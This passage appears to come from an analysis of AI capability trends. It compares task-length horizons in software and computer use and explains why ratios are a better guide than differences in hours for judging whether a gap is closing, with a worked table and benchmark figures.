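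Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task that leading models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's software trend, mostly because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in length (the slope for leading models only), so the length grew by a factor of 10^(0.411 / 0.308) ≈ 22 a year. With METR's steeper slope of 1.08, the same improvement would have multiplied the length by only 2.4 a year, doubling it every nine and a half months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

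### Newer evidence on software and computer use

METR's 2025 values are now well out of date. Its estimate of the software horizon has since reached 719 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratio between the computer-use and software horizons had stayed the same, the computer-use horizon would have been between 7 and 18 minutes by then.

The newer evidence on computer use is harder to convert into minutes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described that model as the best in the world at using a computer, for jobs such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. But a model can lead its rivals at computer use and still be much worse at it than at software tasks. Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had said that agents were still weakest at computer use, though it presented this as a general judgement rather than a measurement.

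We also know little about other domains with short horizons. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of its benchmarks test.

### What it means for a gap to close

METR found that AI was improving at computer use about as fast as at software. Whether the gap is closing depends on what we measure. Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. The success rates below use METR's formula with *β* = 0.6 and no guessing.

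| | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software horizon, minutes | 100 | 800 | 6,400 | 51,200 |
| Computer-use horizon, minutes | 2 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Ratio | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Difference, hours | 1.6 | 13 | 105 | 836 |
| Success on 30-minute software tasks | 74% | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Success on 30-minute computer-use tasks | 9% | 37% | 78% | 96% |

The ratio stays at 50, while the difference grows more than 500-fold. The delay also stays the same, because computer use always needs log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, to reach the level software has now.

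The difference in hours can grow even when the lagging domain is improving faster, so it is a poor test of whether that domain is catching up. If the computer-use horizon doubled every three months instead of four, the ratio would halve every year and the two domains would be level after 5.6 years. But the difference in hours would grow for the first 5.2 years, then disappear in about five months. In comparisons of trends, "closing" should therefore mean that the ratio is falling. By that definition, METR's results showed no clear closing of the gap between software and computer use, and self-driving was falling further behind.

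The difference in hours matters to someone who wants to hand over whole projects, because the value of handing one over depends on the hours it saves, which the ratio alone doesn't show. After two years in this example, that person could expect a model to complete half of the software projects that take a human 107 hours, but half of the computer-use projects that take a human only about two hours.

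Most people, though, have tasks of a fairly fixed length. For someone with half-hour tasks, the gap in success rate between software and computer-use tasks falls from 65 percentage points to 4 over the three years, although the ratio of the horizons never changes. Part of this fall comes from the ceiling effect that also lowers the jaggedness index. Over the same period, computer-use tasks go from failing 3.5 times as often as software tasks to failing about 28 times as often. The user will see far fewer failures overall, but nearly all of them will be in computer use.

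Whether the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is closing also depends on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio. Between the original papers and February 2026, the best scores rose from 47.6% to 74% on GDPval and from 2.5% to 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap grew from 45 points to 70, but the ratio hardly changed, from 19 to 18. By July, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%. GDPval scores can't exceed 100%, so the ratio had fallen to 6.3 or less, but the gap could have been anything up to 84 points.
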